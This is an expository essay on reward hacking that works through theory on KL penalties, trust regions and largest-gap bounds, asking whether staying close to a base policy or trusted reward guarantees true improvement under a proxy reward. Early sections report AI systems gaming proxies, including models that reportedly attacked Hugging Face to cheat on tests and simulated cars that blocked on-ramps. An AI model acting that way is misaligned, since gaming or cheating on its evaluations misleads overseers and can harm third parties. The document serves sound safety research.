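# Whether bounded distance from a trusted reward or policy guarantees safe improvement under a proxy reward

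## Proxy rewards, base policies and what a guarantee would say

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a numerical score called a reward, and gradually shifts towards whatever scored well. Designers rarely have a reward that measures exactly what they want, so they train on a stand-in, called a proxy reward. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) lists some familiar examples: user ratings stand in for helpful conversation, benchmark scores for competence, and passing unit tests for working code.

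Developers use proxy rewards because people's real preferences are expensive to collect, noisy and hard to observe, and because nobody has a simple algorithm for truthfulness or safety (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*). For language models, they mostly choose between a reward model fitted to people's choices among pairs of answers, a second AI model acting as judge, and a program such as a mathematics checker. All three lose information. A fitted reward model reduces many people's context-dependent judgements to one number, an AI judge has blind spots that the trained model can exploit, and a checker covers the final answer but not the reasoning behind it.

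Training then tends to favour behaviour that scores well on the proxy but doesn't serve the aim. In one comic case, a reward model that OpenAI built to give ChatGPT a "Nerdy" persona happened to score outputs higher when they mentioned goblins and similar creatures, and several models ended up mentioning them excessively. Rogero reports a more serious case from July 2026, in which OpenAI models attacked the model repository Hugging Face, apparently to cheat on the tests they were taking.

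For most tasks, nobody can write a perfect proxy reward, so designers can instead accept an imperfect one and try to limit the damage. They can require the proxy to stay close to a trusted reward, meaning one they accept as a standard, or require the trained system to stay close in behaviour to a base policy, usually the system they started from. The final standard in either case is the true reward, which measures how good an outcome was and is usually unavailable during training. Most of the theory treats the trusted reward as equal to the true one. Whether either kind of closeness yields a system at least as good as the old one depends on what "close" and "at least as good" mean, and defining both takes some mathematics.

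### States, actions and occupancy

The usual model is the Markov decision process. At each step the world is in a state s, the agent takes an action a, and the world moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on s and a. One test case in *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) is a simulated diabetes patient, where the state includes the patient's glucose level and the action is a dose of insulin. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. A reward function R assigns a number to each state-action pair, and a discount factor γ, with 0 ≤ γ < 1, makes later rewards count for less.

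One run of a policy produces a sequence of states and actions, and its discounted rewards add up to the return of that run. The return of the policy is the expected value of this total over all its runs. Laidlaw and colleagues write it as

J(π, R) = (1 − γ) · E[ R(s₀, a₀) + γ R(s₁, a₁) + γ² R(s₂, a₂) + … ]

The factor (1 − γ) makes the weights sum to one, so the return has the same scale as the reward for a single step. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) leaves the factor out, which makes its returns ten times larger when γ = 0.9. This choice affects only the constants in a bound. When R is the true reward, J is the true return.

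The occupancy measure records how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there, with later visits discounted:

μ(s, a) = (1 − γ) · Σ γᵗ · Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a), summed over t = 0, 1, 2, …

Its entries are non-negative and sum to one, so it is a probability distribution over state-action pairs. Suppose γ = 0.9 and a policy spends its first step in one state and every later step in another, with only one action available in each. The first state gets weight 0.1 and the second 0.9. If the rewards are 5 and 1, the return is 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4. Summing the discounted rewards step by step and multiplying by 1 − γ gives the same figure.

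That agreement is general. The expected reward at step t is the sum, over all pairs, of the probability of the pair at that step times its reward. Collect the terms for each pair across all steps, and what multiplies R(s, a) is exactly μ(s, a). Hence

J(π, R) = Σ μ(s, a) · R(s, a), summed over all pairs (s, a).

The return is the dot product of the occupancy measure, which accounts for the environment's dynamics, and the reward vector, which represents the objective. Karwowski and colleagues build on this picture. The occupancy measures that policies can achieve form a convex polytope, a many-dimensional solid with flat faces, whose corners correspond to deterministic policies. Finding the best policy for a reward means finding the point in the polytope that is farthest in the direction of the reward vector.

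### The two things a designer can limit

Write q for the occupancy measure of the base policy, p for that of the new policy, R for the true reward and R̃ for the proxy. The improvement in true return is (p − q) · R, and a line of algebra splits it:

(p − q) · R = (p − q) · R̃ − (p − q) · (R̃ − R)

The left side is the true gain. The first term on the right is the proxy gain, which the designers can measure. The second is a correction that they cannot measure, and it pairs the change in behaviour, p − q, with the error in the reward, R̃ − R. Every guarantee of improvement must keep this correction smaller than the proxy gain, which a designer can try to do by limiting the error or the change in behaviour.

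One can limit the error by capping the largest difference between R̃ and R over all states and actions, capping the angle between the two as vectors, or requiring that they correlate on the states and actions that the base policy visits. These conditions differ, and the raw difference can be misleading. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives the simplest case, a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant. Its values are wrong everywhere, possibly by a lot, but it ranks all outputs correctly. Since p and q each sum to one, the constant cancels out of (p − q) · (R̃ − R), and the true gain equals the proxy gain.

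Limiting the change in behaviour is already standard practice for language models. In training from human feedback, as Wang and colleagues describe it, the objective is the average proxy reward minus a coefficient β times a divergence between the new model and a reference model. Another method, best-of-n, draws n answers from the base policy and returns the one with the highest proxy score. This changes the distribution of answers without any retraining. Wahi cites a bound on the resulting KL divergence (defined below) of at most log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 1.8 for n = 16.

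The relevant distance is the change in behaviour, whatever the size of the intervention. A one-line change to a prompt can alter a model's outputs substantially, while a long addition may do little, so capping the number of edited words does not bound this distance. Wahi also argues that distance alone cannot rank systems by their vulnerability. A small shift may make a nearby exploit much more likely, while a large one may move the policy to a region where the proxy is accurate. The correction in the formula above depends on the angle between the two vectors as well as their lengths.

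### Total variation, KL and chi-squared

Three measures of distance recur in the theory. Gibbs and Su (2002), in *On Choosing and Bounding Probability Metrics*, collect their definitions. For a new distribution p and a base distribution q over outcomes x:

Total variation distance = ½ · Σ |p(x) − q(x)|

KL divergence = Σ p(x) · log( p(x) / q(x) )

Chi-squared divergence = Σ (p(x) − q(x))² / q(x)

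Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event, and it lies between 0 and 1. Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, under the new distribution, of the logarithm of the ratio of new to base probability. Chi-squared divergence is the average squared relative change in probability under the base distribution. KL and chi-squared have no upper limit, and both are infinite if the new distribution gives any probability to an outcome that was impossible under the base.

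An example with two outcomes shows how they differ. In each row below, a tenth of the probability moves from one outcome to the other (logarithms are natural).

| Base → new | Total variation | KL | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) → (0.4, 0.6) | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| (0.99, 0.01) → (0.89, 0.11) | 0.10 | 0.17 | 1.01 |

Total variation is the same for both changes. But in the second row a one-in-a-hundred outcome becomes eleven times as likely, which makes KL about eight times larger than in the first row and chi-squared about twenty-five times larger. This difference matters because optimising against a flawed proxy often makes rare behaviour common.

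Chi-squared also depends on the direction of the change. Reversing the second change, so that the policy moves from (0.89, 0.11) to (0.99, 0.01), lowers chi-squared to 0.10. Gibbs and Su warn that authors differ on the order of the arguments, that some define total variation as twice the value above, and that some take the square root of chi-squared. Here, the new policy comes first and the base policy second. Laidlaw and colleagues write chi-squared as the average of p/q − 1 under the new distribution, which gives the same number.

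One can measure the distance between policies by comparing their occupancy measures or their action probabilities in each state. The two comparisons coincide for a single decision but can differ greatly over a long run, since a slightly different dose at each step may take a patient to very different glucose levels.

### Reward hacking, measured against a base policy

People use "reward hacking" loosely for any case in which a system scores well but does badly. Proving a theorem requires a stricter definition, and Laidlaw and colleagues identify two difficulties in giving one. The first is deciding what counts as a proxy. An agent that maximises the negative of the true reward will do terribly, but nobody would call that hacking, because the objective was never a reasonable stand-in. The second is deciding how bad the result has to be, since an agent that does slightly less well than the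 best possible one hasn't hacked anything.

Their solution uses the base policy for both. A correlated proxy correlates positively with the true reward over the states and actions the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy has a lower true return than the base policy. In a talk on the work, *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, Laidlaw (2025) describes the base policy as the behaviour the designers had in mind when they wrote the reward, or the behaviour that supplied the data from which they learned it.

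In their traffic simulator, for example, a few autonomous cars share a road with human drivers. The true reward is the negative of everyone's total commute time, and the proxy is average speed. The proxy is sensible under ordinary human driving, since faster traffic means shorter commutes. But the autonomous cars, trained on average speed alone, learned to block the on-ramps. Traffic on the highway sped up, the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely, and the true return fell far below that of human driving.

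This standard is fairly permissive. An earlier definition by Skalse and colleagues (2022) required that no policy could exploit the proxy, and only proxies equivalent to the true reward up to scaling met it. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts the base-policy version and calls it less strict. The base-policy version excludes some behaviour that most people would describe as gaming. Wahi reports a prompt edit that raised an AI judge's pass rate for well-aligned rationales from 23.1% to 80.0% by copying vocabulary the judge favoured, while precision at finding defects, which was the actual task, did not change. If precision is the true reward, this edit does not count as hacking under the base-policy definition, because precision did not fall.

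Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, object to the definition on two grounds. The base policy is a free choice, so a policy that performs worse than a very good base policy may still be useful. A single threshold also puts a policy that is barely worse than the base in the same class as a ruinous one. They instead measure performance against two reference points. Baseline value is the value obtained if nobody deploys an agent, and orthogonal value is the value of a course of events unrelated to human preferences, roughly what would remain if the benefits of past human effort disappeared. Performance is η-catastrophic when it has dropped at least a fraction η of the way from baseline value to orthogonal value. In their toy gridworld, the baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0, so performance at or below 3.9 is 0.5-catastrophic.

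The first objection seems manageable. If the base policy is the one the designers would otherwise run, doing worse than it is a real loss to them, however good or bad that policy is. The second objection is stronger. A bound on the worst possible drop in true return gives the size of that drop, but judging whether it is minor, like a broken vase, or disastrous requires something like Marklund and colleagues' scale.

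### Average, unlikely, never

This definition of reward hacking concerns an average, because true return is an expectation over runs. A policy that earns 0.5 on every run has the same return as one that earns 1 on 99 runs in 100 and −49 on the other. A hospital or an airline would not treat these policies as equivalent. So "no worse than before" can describe guarantees of quite different strength. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) give formal versions of them in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*.

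- **The average is no worse.** The new policy's true return is at least the base policy's. The counterpart in the survey is a cap on the expected total of some safety cost.
- **A bad run is unlikely.** Fix a level b below which a run counts as bad, and require that the chance of a run below b be at most some small δ. The survey's version caps the probability that a run ever enters a set of unsafe states.
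- **No run is bad.** The chance of a run below b is zero. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*, express this as a budget: with probability one, the total damage in a run never exceeds a fixed allowance.

Ruling out bad runs also makes them unlikely. But neither promise about single runs generally ensures that the average return is no lower than the base policy's, because a policy can avoid every disaster and still be mediocre. Ruling out bad runs does ensure this if the designers set b at or above the base policy's return. Making bad runs unlikely does not, even with b set that high, because the rare bad runs can be bad enough to pull the average below the base policy's. The promise about the average doesn't ensure the promises about single runs either, as the policy with the −49 shows. The strictest promise, ruling out bad runs,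 is also hard to achieve through training alone. Wahi notes that an ordinary language model gives every permitted text some probability above zero, so if any permitted text is bad enough, something other than training has to forbid it outright.

### One decision with three actions

A small example lets the reader check each kind of limit by hand. An agent chooses once among A, B and C. A could stand for an unhelpful refusal, B for a sound answer, and C for a fluent but harmful fabrication that raters score highly.

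| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy's probability | 0.5 | 0.499 | 0.001 |
| True reward | 0 | 1 | −10 |
| Proxy reward | 0 | 1 | 5 |

With one decision, the occupancy measure is the list of action probabilities. The base policy's true return is 0.499 − 0.01 = 0.489, and its proxy return is 0.504. The proxy is wrong only about C, which the base policy chooses one time in a thousand. Under the base policy, the proxy has a correlation of about 0.65 with the true reward, so it is a correlated proxy. It is also hackable, because the policy that maximises it always picks C and has a true return of −10.

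Training that stops short of that extreme could end in many places. Here are three.

| | Probabilities of A, B, C | Proxy gain | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 0, 0.999, 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Policy 2 | 0.4, 0.499, 0.101 | 0.5 | −1.0 |
| Policy 3 | 0, 0.959, 0.041 | 0.66 | 0.06 |

Each gain is the policy's return minus the base policy's return. A designer who saw only the proxy column would have no reason to prefer Policy 1 to Policy 2, and would prefer Policy 3 to both. Later sections cover which limits distinguish the three policies.

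## Trust regions guarantee improvement only in the reward being optimised

A designer who can measure only the proxy can still limit how far the policy moves at each update. The policies within a fixed distance of the current one form a trust region, and a well-known theorem shows how an agent can choose its next policy from nearby without ever lowering its return. This guarantee covers only the return in the reward the agent trains on. The distance limit applies to each update separately, so it doesn't cap how far the policy moves from where training began.

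### Advantages and the surrogate objective

For a policy π, let V(s) be the expected discounted total reward from state s onwards. Let Q(s, a) be the same total if the agent first takes action a and then follows π. The advantage of a in s is

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

It measures how much better action a is than what π does on average in that state. Its average over π's own choices is zero in every state.

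Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, showed that the advantages of an old policy determine the return of any new one:

J(new) = J(old) + expected discounted sum of A_old(s, a) along runs of the new policy

The proof is short. On average, the advantage of a step equals its reward, plus γ times V at the next state, minus V at the present one. Along a run the V terms cancel, except for the first, and what remains is the run's total reward minus the old policy's value at the start. (The formulas from here on leave out the factor 1 − γ, as most of this literature does, so returns are 100 times larger when γ = 0.99.)

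This formula needs runs of the new policy, and the designers have data only from the old one. So they use a surrogate, which keeps the new policy's action probabilities but weights states by how often the old policy visited them:

L(new) = J(old) + Σ ρ_old(s) · Σ π_new(a | s) · A_old(s, a)

Here ρ_old(s) is the old policy's discounted number of visits to s. The surrogate and the real return have the same value and the same slope at the old policy, so a small enough step that raises one also raises the other. This doesn't establish how small the step must be.

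An invented example shows how a large step can fail. A doctor decides whether to give drug X and then whether to give drug Y. Either drug alone is worth +1, but the two together are worth −10. The old policy gives neither. Its exact advantages are 1 for X and 1 for Y, because under the old policy no patient has taken X before the second decision. Suppose a new policy gives each drug independently with probability α. The surrogate predicts a gain of 2α, but the real gain is 2α − 12α². At α = 0.1, the predicted gain is 0.2 and the real gain is 0.08. At α = 1, the predicted gain is 2 and the real result is −10. The surrogate correctly accounts for a single departure from the old policy but leaves out the combined effect of two departures in the same run, so its error grows with α².

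### From mixtures to trust regions

Kakade and Langford's remedy, conservative policy iteration, finds a policy π′ with a positive average advantage over the states the current policy visits. It then adopts a mixture that follows π′ with probability α at each step and the current policy otherwise. Adopting π′ outright could do serious damage because it may be worse in some states. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, returns are normalised to the same scale, and the average advantage is 𝔸, then α = (1 − γ)𝔸/4 guarantees a gain in return of at least 𝔸²/8. With γ = 0.99 and 𝔸 = 0.1, α is 1/4,000 and the guaranteed gain is 0.00125.

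Few people want to train mixtures of policies. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, extended the guarantee to any new policy, however the designers obtain it:

J(new) ≥ L(new) − C · (largest KL divergence in any state), with C = 4εγ/(1 − γ)²

In this formula, ε is the largest absolute advantage over all states and actions. The KL divergence between the two policies' action probabilities is an average under the old policy, the reverse of the order defined earlier.

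The proof runs the two policies side by side on the same random numbers. If their action probabilities differ by at most α in total variation in every state, one can arrange for them to choose the same action with probability at least 1 − α. From there:

1. Only disagreements contribute to the new policy's average advantage in a state, since the old policy's own average is zero. So this quantity is at most 2αε in size.
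2. The two runs are in the same state at step t unless they have already disagreed, which has probability at most 1 − (1 − α)ᵗ.
3. The surrogate's error at step t is therefore at most 4εα(1 − (1 − α)ᵗ). Discounting and summing over all steps gives at most 4εγα²/(1 − γ)².
4. Squared total variation never exceeds KL divergence, so KL can replace α².

Maximising the right-hand side of the bound at each update guarantees that the return never decreases. At the old policy, the right-hand side equals J(old) because the KL divergence is zero. Its maximum is therefore at least J(old), and the new policy's return is at least that maximum.

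### How loose the bound is

If γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, then C = 4 × 0.99/0.0001 = 39,600, and the penalty for a KL divergence of 0.01 is 396. Kakade and Langford's identity limits the gain from any change of policy to ε/(1 − γ) = 100, which is less than the penalty, so the theorem does not guarantee any improvement at that distance.

The theorem can still guarantee improvement for very small steps. The surrogate gain is at most 200α and the penalty is 39,600α², so the guaranteed gain can be positive only if α is below about 0.005, which means the new policy can shift at most about half a percent of its action probability in any state. The largest gain the theorem could guarantee for one update is about 0.25, on a scale where the maximum is 100.

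Schulman and colleagues noted that the theoretical penalty would make steps very small. Their practical algorithm, TRPO, replaces the penalty with a hard limit on KL, averages the KL over visited states because checking every state is infeasible, and ignores errors in the estimated advantages. They set the limit to 0.01, with γ = 0.99, and trained simulated robots to swim, hop and walk. Returns usually rose in these experiments, but the theorem gives no useful guarantee at these settings.

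Averaging the KL also removes a protection, because a small average does not guarantee a small maximum. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives a counterexample in which two policies differ sharply in one situation and agree everywhere else. As that situation becomes rarer, the average KL shrinks towards zero while the maximum stays the same.

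Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, proved a bound that does work with an average:

J(new) − J(old) ≥ 1/(1 − γ) · average of [ A_old(s, a) − (2γε′/(1 − γ)) · TV(s) ]

The average is over states the old policy visits and actions the new policy takes. TV(s) is the total variation between the two policies in state s, and ε′ is the largest absolute value, over states, of the new policy's average advantage. Designers can estimate most of the bound from the old policy's data, though ε′ is still a maximum over all states. For a TRPO-style update with average KL at most δ, the bound implies that the return falls by at most √(2δ)·γε′/(1 − γ)². With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε′ = 1, that is about 1,400, again far more than the return can fall. Achiam and colleagues apply the same reasoning to limits on safety costs. There too, the guaranteed update would take steps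 that are too small, so they use an approximate one.

The guarantee is weaker for long language-model outputs, because each token (a word or piece of a word) counts as a step. For an answer of 4,096 tokens with a KL of 0.0001 per token and a maximum reward of 1, Li and colleagues calculate that the classical bound allows an error of up to 1,677 in the surrogate. Their own bounds are much tighter, but the best still allows an error of between 4.1 and 8.2 in the same example.

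### What practical algorithms keep

Most language-model training uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO) or a variant of it. PPO compares the new and old probabilities of each sampled token and, once their ratio leaves a range such as 0.8 to 1.2, removes the incentive to push it further. It has no explicit trust region. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the comparison as a noisy, one-sample estimate of total variation. Raising a token's probability from 0.0001 to 0.01 gives a ratio of 100 and triggers the clipping, while lowering one from 0.99 to 0.80 gives a ratio of 0.81 and doesn't, even though the first change moves only about 0.01 of probability and the second moves 0.19. The paper proposes limiting the estimated divergence directly, which made training faster and more stable in its experiments.

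For a proxy that is wrong about rare outputs, I would expect that change to remove a brake.

In the three-action example, raising the probability of C from 0.001 to 0.101 is a change of only 0.1 in total variation, but it multiplies that probability by 101. If clipping limited the ratio to 1.2 per update, C would take about 34 updates to reach a probability of one half. Clipping would only delay the drift towards C, but the delay would give the designers time to notice it.

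In practice, methods keep the theorem's surrogate, limit each update in some way, and measure that limit from the policy that generated the data. Qi and colleagues found that these features matter for stability. On 1,460 mathematics problems that the starting model could already solve, methods with no trust region eventually collapsed, as did methods that measured the limit from a recomputed policy. But the theorem's guarantee of improvement mostly no longer holds. *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025) notes that even conservative policy iteration has no version for function approximators, such as neural networks, that guarantees improvement at every step.

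### The guarantee follows the proxy

Even if an algorithm satisfied the theorem exactly, the guarantee would cover only the reward used to compute the advantages, because the reward enters the theorem nowhere else. If the advantages come from the proxy, every step of the proof still holds, and the conclusion is that proxy return never falls, with no guarantee about the true reward.

One can add it. Achiam (2016), in *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration*, proved a version of the bound for advantages that contain errors, with an extra penalty of twice the largest error in each state times the total variation there. Achiam had estimation error in mind, but the inequality holds whatever the source of the error, so one can treat the proxy's advantages as a faulty estimate of the true ones. For a single decision it becomes

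true gain ≥ proxy gain − 2c · TV

where c is the largest gap between the two sets of advantages. In the three-action example c is about 15, because of action C, so the penalty is about 30 per unit of total variation. Moving probability from A to C, the most profitable change available, raises proxy return by only 5 per unit. The bound is therefore negative at every distance, and taking shorter steps doesn't help, because the gain and the penalty shrink together.

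Being closer to the base policy does not ensure a better true return. Policy 2, which lost 1.0 in true return, has a total variation distance of 0.1 from the base policy and a KL divergence of 0.38. Policy 1, which gained 0.5, is farther away on both measures, with a total variation distance of 0.5 and a KL divergence of 0.69. Any limit on either measure that allows Policy 1 therefore also allows Policy 2.

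Repeated updates cause a further problem. Suppose each update multiplies an action's probability by e raised to 0.05 times its proxy reward, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. The resulting policy has the highest proxy return of all policies at the same KL divergence from the current one. Each update moves the policy by a KL of at most 0.008, within the limit of 0.01 that Schulman and colleagues used. There is only one decision, so updates can't affect later states. The surrogate is therefore exact, the theorem's penalty is zero, and every update satisfies the theorem.

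| Updates | A | B | C | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.499 | 0.001 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 7 | 0.412 | 0.583 | 0.005 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| 13 | 0.337 | 0.645 | 0.017 | 0.73 | 0.47 |
| 20 | 0.249 | 0.677 | 0.074 | 1.05 | −0.06 |
| 30 | 0.110 | 0.492 | 0.398 | 2.48 | −3.49 |
| 50 | 0.002 | 0.022 | 0.976 | 4.90 | −9.74 |

Proxy return rises at every update. True return rises for seven updates, drops below its starting value by the thirteenth, and ends close to the worst possible value. Adding up the KL divergences of the separate updates understates how far the policy has moved. Fifty updates of at most 0.008 each sum to at most 0.4, but the final policy has a KL of 6.6 from the base policy. This is because KL behaves like a squared distance for small changes, so ten equal steps in one direction produce roughly a hundred times the KL of one step.

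### A limit from the previous policy or from a fixed one

The obvious repair is to measure distance from a fixed policy, as the KL penalty with coefficient β described earlier does. For a single decision, the policy that maximises the penalised reward is exactly the base policy with each probability multiplied by e^(proxy reward/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. Varying β gives the same policies as in the table. However long training continues, the policy settles at the row for 20 updates with β = 1, and at the row for 7 with β of about 2.9.

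So a fixed anchor does something that a step limit can't do, which is to end the drift. Whether it ends the drift in time depends on β, and the designers can't see the last column of the table when they choose it. A policy that always picks C has a KL of about 6.9 from the base policy. At β = 0.04 that costs 0.28, against a proxy gain of 4.5. (The right size for β depends on the scale of the rewards, and for some proxies with rare extreme values no KL penalty is reliable.)

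Language-model training often uses both limits, and their names are easy to confuse. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) distinguishes the reference policy, which is usually a frozen copy of the starting model, from the "old" policy used for the step limit, which is updated throughout training.

Papers from 2026 suggest that the frozen reference remains standard in training from human feedback. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, says such training typically includes the penalty because the policy may otherwise exploit errors in the reward model. Practice varies more where a program checks the answers. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) gives 0.04 as an example of a common coefficient and treats β = 1 as a stress test. Qi and colleagues' training objectives limit each step but have no penalty for leaving a fixed reference. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026),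 in *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization*, start from the TRPO theorem and then train with PPO clipping. None of this shows how often the companies with the largest models keep the penalty.

Developers often keep a KL penalty for stability. In *Ring-Zero* (2026), which covers trillion-parameter training, removing the penalty for leaving the reference model made the reward crash. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) reports a similar collapse when rewards were sparse, but its penalty was on distance from the policy that generated the latest data. Both results concern the reward being trained on, so they are weak evidence about whether the penalty protects against a bad proxy.

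Some recent methods keep the penalty but change the reference during training. *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (2026) argues that a fixed reference sacrifices reward for stability, and proposes a constraint that adapts as the policy changes. *ARMOR* (2026) resets the reference to the best model so far, and says this matches practice in long training runs. Moving the reference lets the policy drift again. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that if each round of training reaches its optimum, i rounds with resets produce the same policy as a fixed reference with β divided by i. The table above shows the case of β = 20 with a reset after every update.

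Even so, that paper found that resets worked better in training from human feedback than either a fixed penalty or one that weakened on the same schedule. It attributes this to each reset keeping the policy near a region where the reward model had proved good in the previous round. That is plausible, and it means the benefit depends on where the previous round ended. In the table, a reset after seven updates would anchor the agent to a policy better than the base, while a reset after twenty would anchor it to one that is already worse than the base but has a higher proxy return.

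## Limiting the largest gap between the two rewards

A limit on how far the policy moves protects the true return only if the proxy is accurate enough where the policy can reach. Designers can ensure this by making the proxy accurate everywhere. If they know that the proxy differs from the true reward by at most g for every state and action, they get a guarantee that holds however far the policy moves, and its proof is very short.

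### The guarantee over a whole run

The proof below assumes runs of H steps without discounting. R is the true reward and R̃ is the proxy. The occupancy measures of the base policy and the new policy are d and d′. They count expected visits per run, so the entries of each sum to H instead of 1.

1. As before, the true gain is the proxy gain, m, minus the correction (d′ − d) · (R̃ − R).
2. The correction is at most the sum of all the absolute differences |d′ − d|, times the largest error g.
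3. At any one step, each policy has a probability distribution over state-action pairs, and the absolute differences between two distributions sum to at most 2. Over H steps they sum to at most 2H.

Therefore

true gain ≥ m − 2Hg

The factor of 2 appears because the proxy reward may be too low for everything the base policy does and too high for everything the new policy does. With discounting, 1/(1 − γ) replaces H.

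### Whether proxy gains transfer "safely"

Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, use this bound to argue that raising the proxy return "safely" improves the true objective once the proxy is accurate enough. They train a language model to imitate 100,000 demonstration answers, then train it further with a reward for each token. That reward is the token's log probability under the finished imitation model minus its log probability under a checkpoint saved halfway through that imitation training.

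The claim is correct as a conditional statement, but the theorem guarantees nothing unless the average proxy reward per token rises by more than twice the gap. With a gap of 0.01 per token, the proxy return for a 500-token answer must rise by more than 2 × 500 × 0.01 = 10. At 1,024 tokens, the length of the longest answers in the experiments, it must rise by more than 20.

That may be achievable, depending on the scale of the reward. A gap as small as 0.01 is less plausible, because a token whose probability rose from 0.01 to 0.1 between the two checkpoints gets a reward of 2.3, and such log-ratios have no upper limit. The paper never measures the gap, which would require knowing the true reward.

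Its experiments suggest that the proxy is useful. With GPT-4o as judge, the further-trained models had win rates of 55% to 67% against the models they started from, across four base models and three benchmarks. But a small change to the proxy can remove this benefit. When Li, Vu and colleagues left out the halfway checkpoint and rewarded each token by its log-probability alone, the win rate fell below 50% in 11 of 12 comparisons, even though by their theory this simpler reward has the same optimal policies as the true one. Log-probabilities are never positive, so shorter answers tend to score higher.

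*Density-Guided Bootstrap Boundaries for Latent World-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a paper on agents that learn a model of their environment, derives a bound of the same form, the estimated gain minus twice the largest error. It concludes that its method cannot guarantee improvement because nothing in the method keeps that error small. The same conclusion seems right for *Beyond Imitation*.

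### A sharper bound for one decision

The bound above is looser than necessary for two reasons. It counts a constant offset between the rewards as an error, although an offset doesn't affect how policies compare when all runs have the same length. It also allows for a complete change of behaviour even if the policy has barely changed.

For a single decision, both faults are easy to fix. Let M be the range of the error, meaning its highest value minus its lowest. Since a constant offset cancels out, one can subtract the midpoint of the range from the error, and the largest remaining error is M/2. The absolute differences between the new probabilities p and the base probabilities q sum to twice the total variation distance (TV), so

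true gain ≥ proxy gain − M · TV

The same argument covers longer runs if p and q are normalised occupancy measures and the returns are on the per-step scale.

In the three-action example, the proxy scores A and B correctly and overrates C by 15, so M = 15. That halves the penalty of about 30 per unit of total variation in Achiam's bound.

| | TV | Proxy gain | Lower bound on true gain | True gain |
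|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 0.5 | 0.50 | −7.00 | 0.50 |
| Policy 2 | 0.1 | 0.50 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Policy 3 | 0.5 | 0.66 | −6.84 | 0.06 |

The bound is exact for Policy 2 because all the probability that moved went from an action with the lowest error to the action with the highest. Policy 1 lost nothing because it moved probability between two actions that the proxy scores correctly, but the bound depends only on how much probability moved. The bound therefore ranks the three policies in exactly the wrong order, so a designer who chose the policy with the best guarantee would choose the worst one.

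Even with the penalty halved to 15 per unit, no policy in this example can have a positive bound, because the proxy return rises by at most 5 per unit. In general, the bound can guarantee an improvement only if the proxy's range is wider than the range of its errors.

This condition can fail even for a fairly good proxy. In Wahi's example with five possible outputs, one proxy runs from 0 to 1 and its errors run from −0.10 to 0.90. Both ranges have width 1, so the bound cannot guarantee any improvement. Yet best-of-n selection with this proxy raises the true return from 0.31 to about 0.68 at the best n. With much larger n, the true return falls to about 0.10.

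### The version with KL divergence

Designers usually limit KL divergence instead of total variation. Pinsker's inequality connects them: total variation is at most √(KL/2). Substituting this gives

true gain ≥ proxy gain − M · √(KL/2)

Wahi uses this inequality to compare retraining a model, selecting among its outputs and rewriting its prompt. It applies to all three, as long as the designers control the KL divergence of the resulting behaviour, and it limits how much the proxy's overestimate can grow relative to the base policy. Wahi stresses that this does not guarantee better performance on the task, and that the limit can be loose. For instance, if both rewards lie between 0 and 1, M can be as large as 2. Best-of-16 has a KL divergence of at most about 1.8, so the inequality limits the overestimate's growth to 1.92, but it could not exceed 2 under any policy.

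Pinsker's inequality is especially loose when a rare action becomes common. Policy 2 has a KL of 0.38, so the inequality limits its total variation to 0.43, but the actual value is 0.1. Using 0.43 instead of 0.1 lowers the policy's bound from −1.0 to −6.0.

A tighter KL limit does not by itself guarantee improvement. For a small KL budget, the best available policy raises the proxy return by about σ · √(2 · KL), where σ is the standard deviation of the proxy under the base policy. The penalty is M · √(KL/2). Both are proportional to the square root of the budget, so shrinking the budget doesn't change which is larger. The guarantee is positive only if σ exceeds M/2, which depends on the proxy. In the three-action example, σ is 0.52 and M/2 is 7.5, so a small KL limit gives no guarantee.

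### Maximising the proxy completely

Since the largest-gap guarantee holds at any distance from the base policy, it also covers an agent that maximises the proxy completely. The usual measure here is regret, the amount by which a policy's true return falls short of the best possible. Let π* be the best policy for the true reward and π̂ the best for the proxy. One can get from the true return of π* to that of π̂ in three steps:

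1. Score π* by the proxy instead of the true reward. This changes its return by at most g/(1 − γ).
2. Replace π* with π̂. The proxy return cannot fall, because π̂ maximises it.
3. Score π̂ by the true reward again. This changes its return by at most g/(1 − γ).

The regret is therefore at most 2g/(1 − γ). If γ = 0.99, g = 0.01 and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the regret is at most 2, while discounted returns can range from 0 to 100. *Model approximation* (2024), a set of course notes, proves a more general theorem that also allows for errors in the agent's model of its environment, and credits it to Müller (1997).

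This also means that maximising the proxy cannot produce a policy worse than the base policy if the base policy's regret is at least 2g/(1 − γ). The better the base policy is, the more accurate the proxy has to be for this guarantee to hold.

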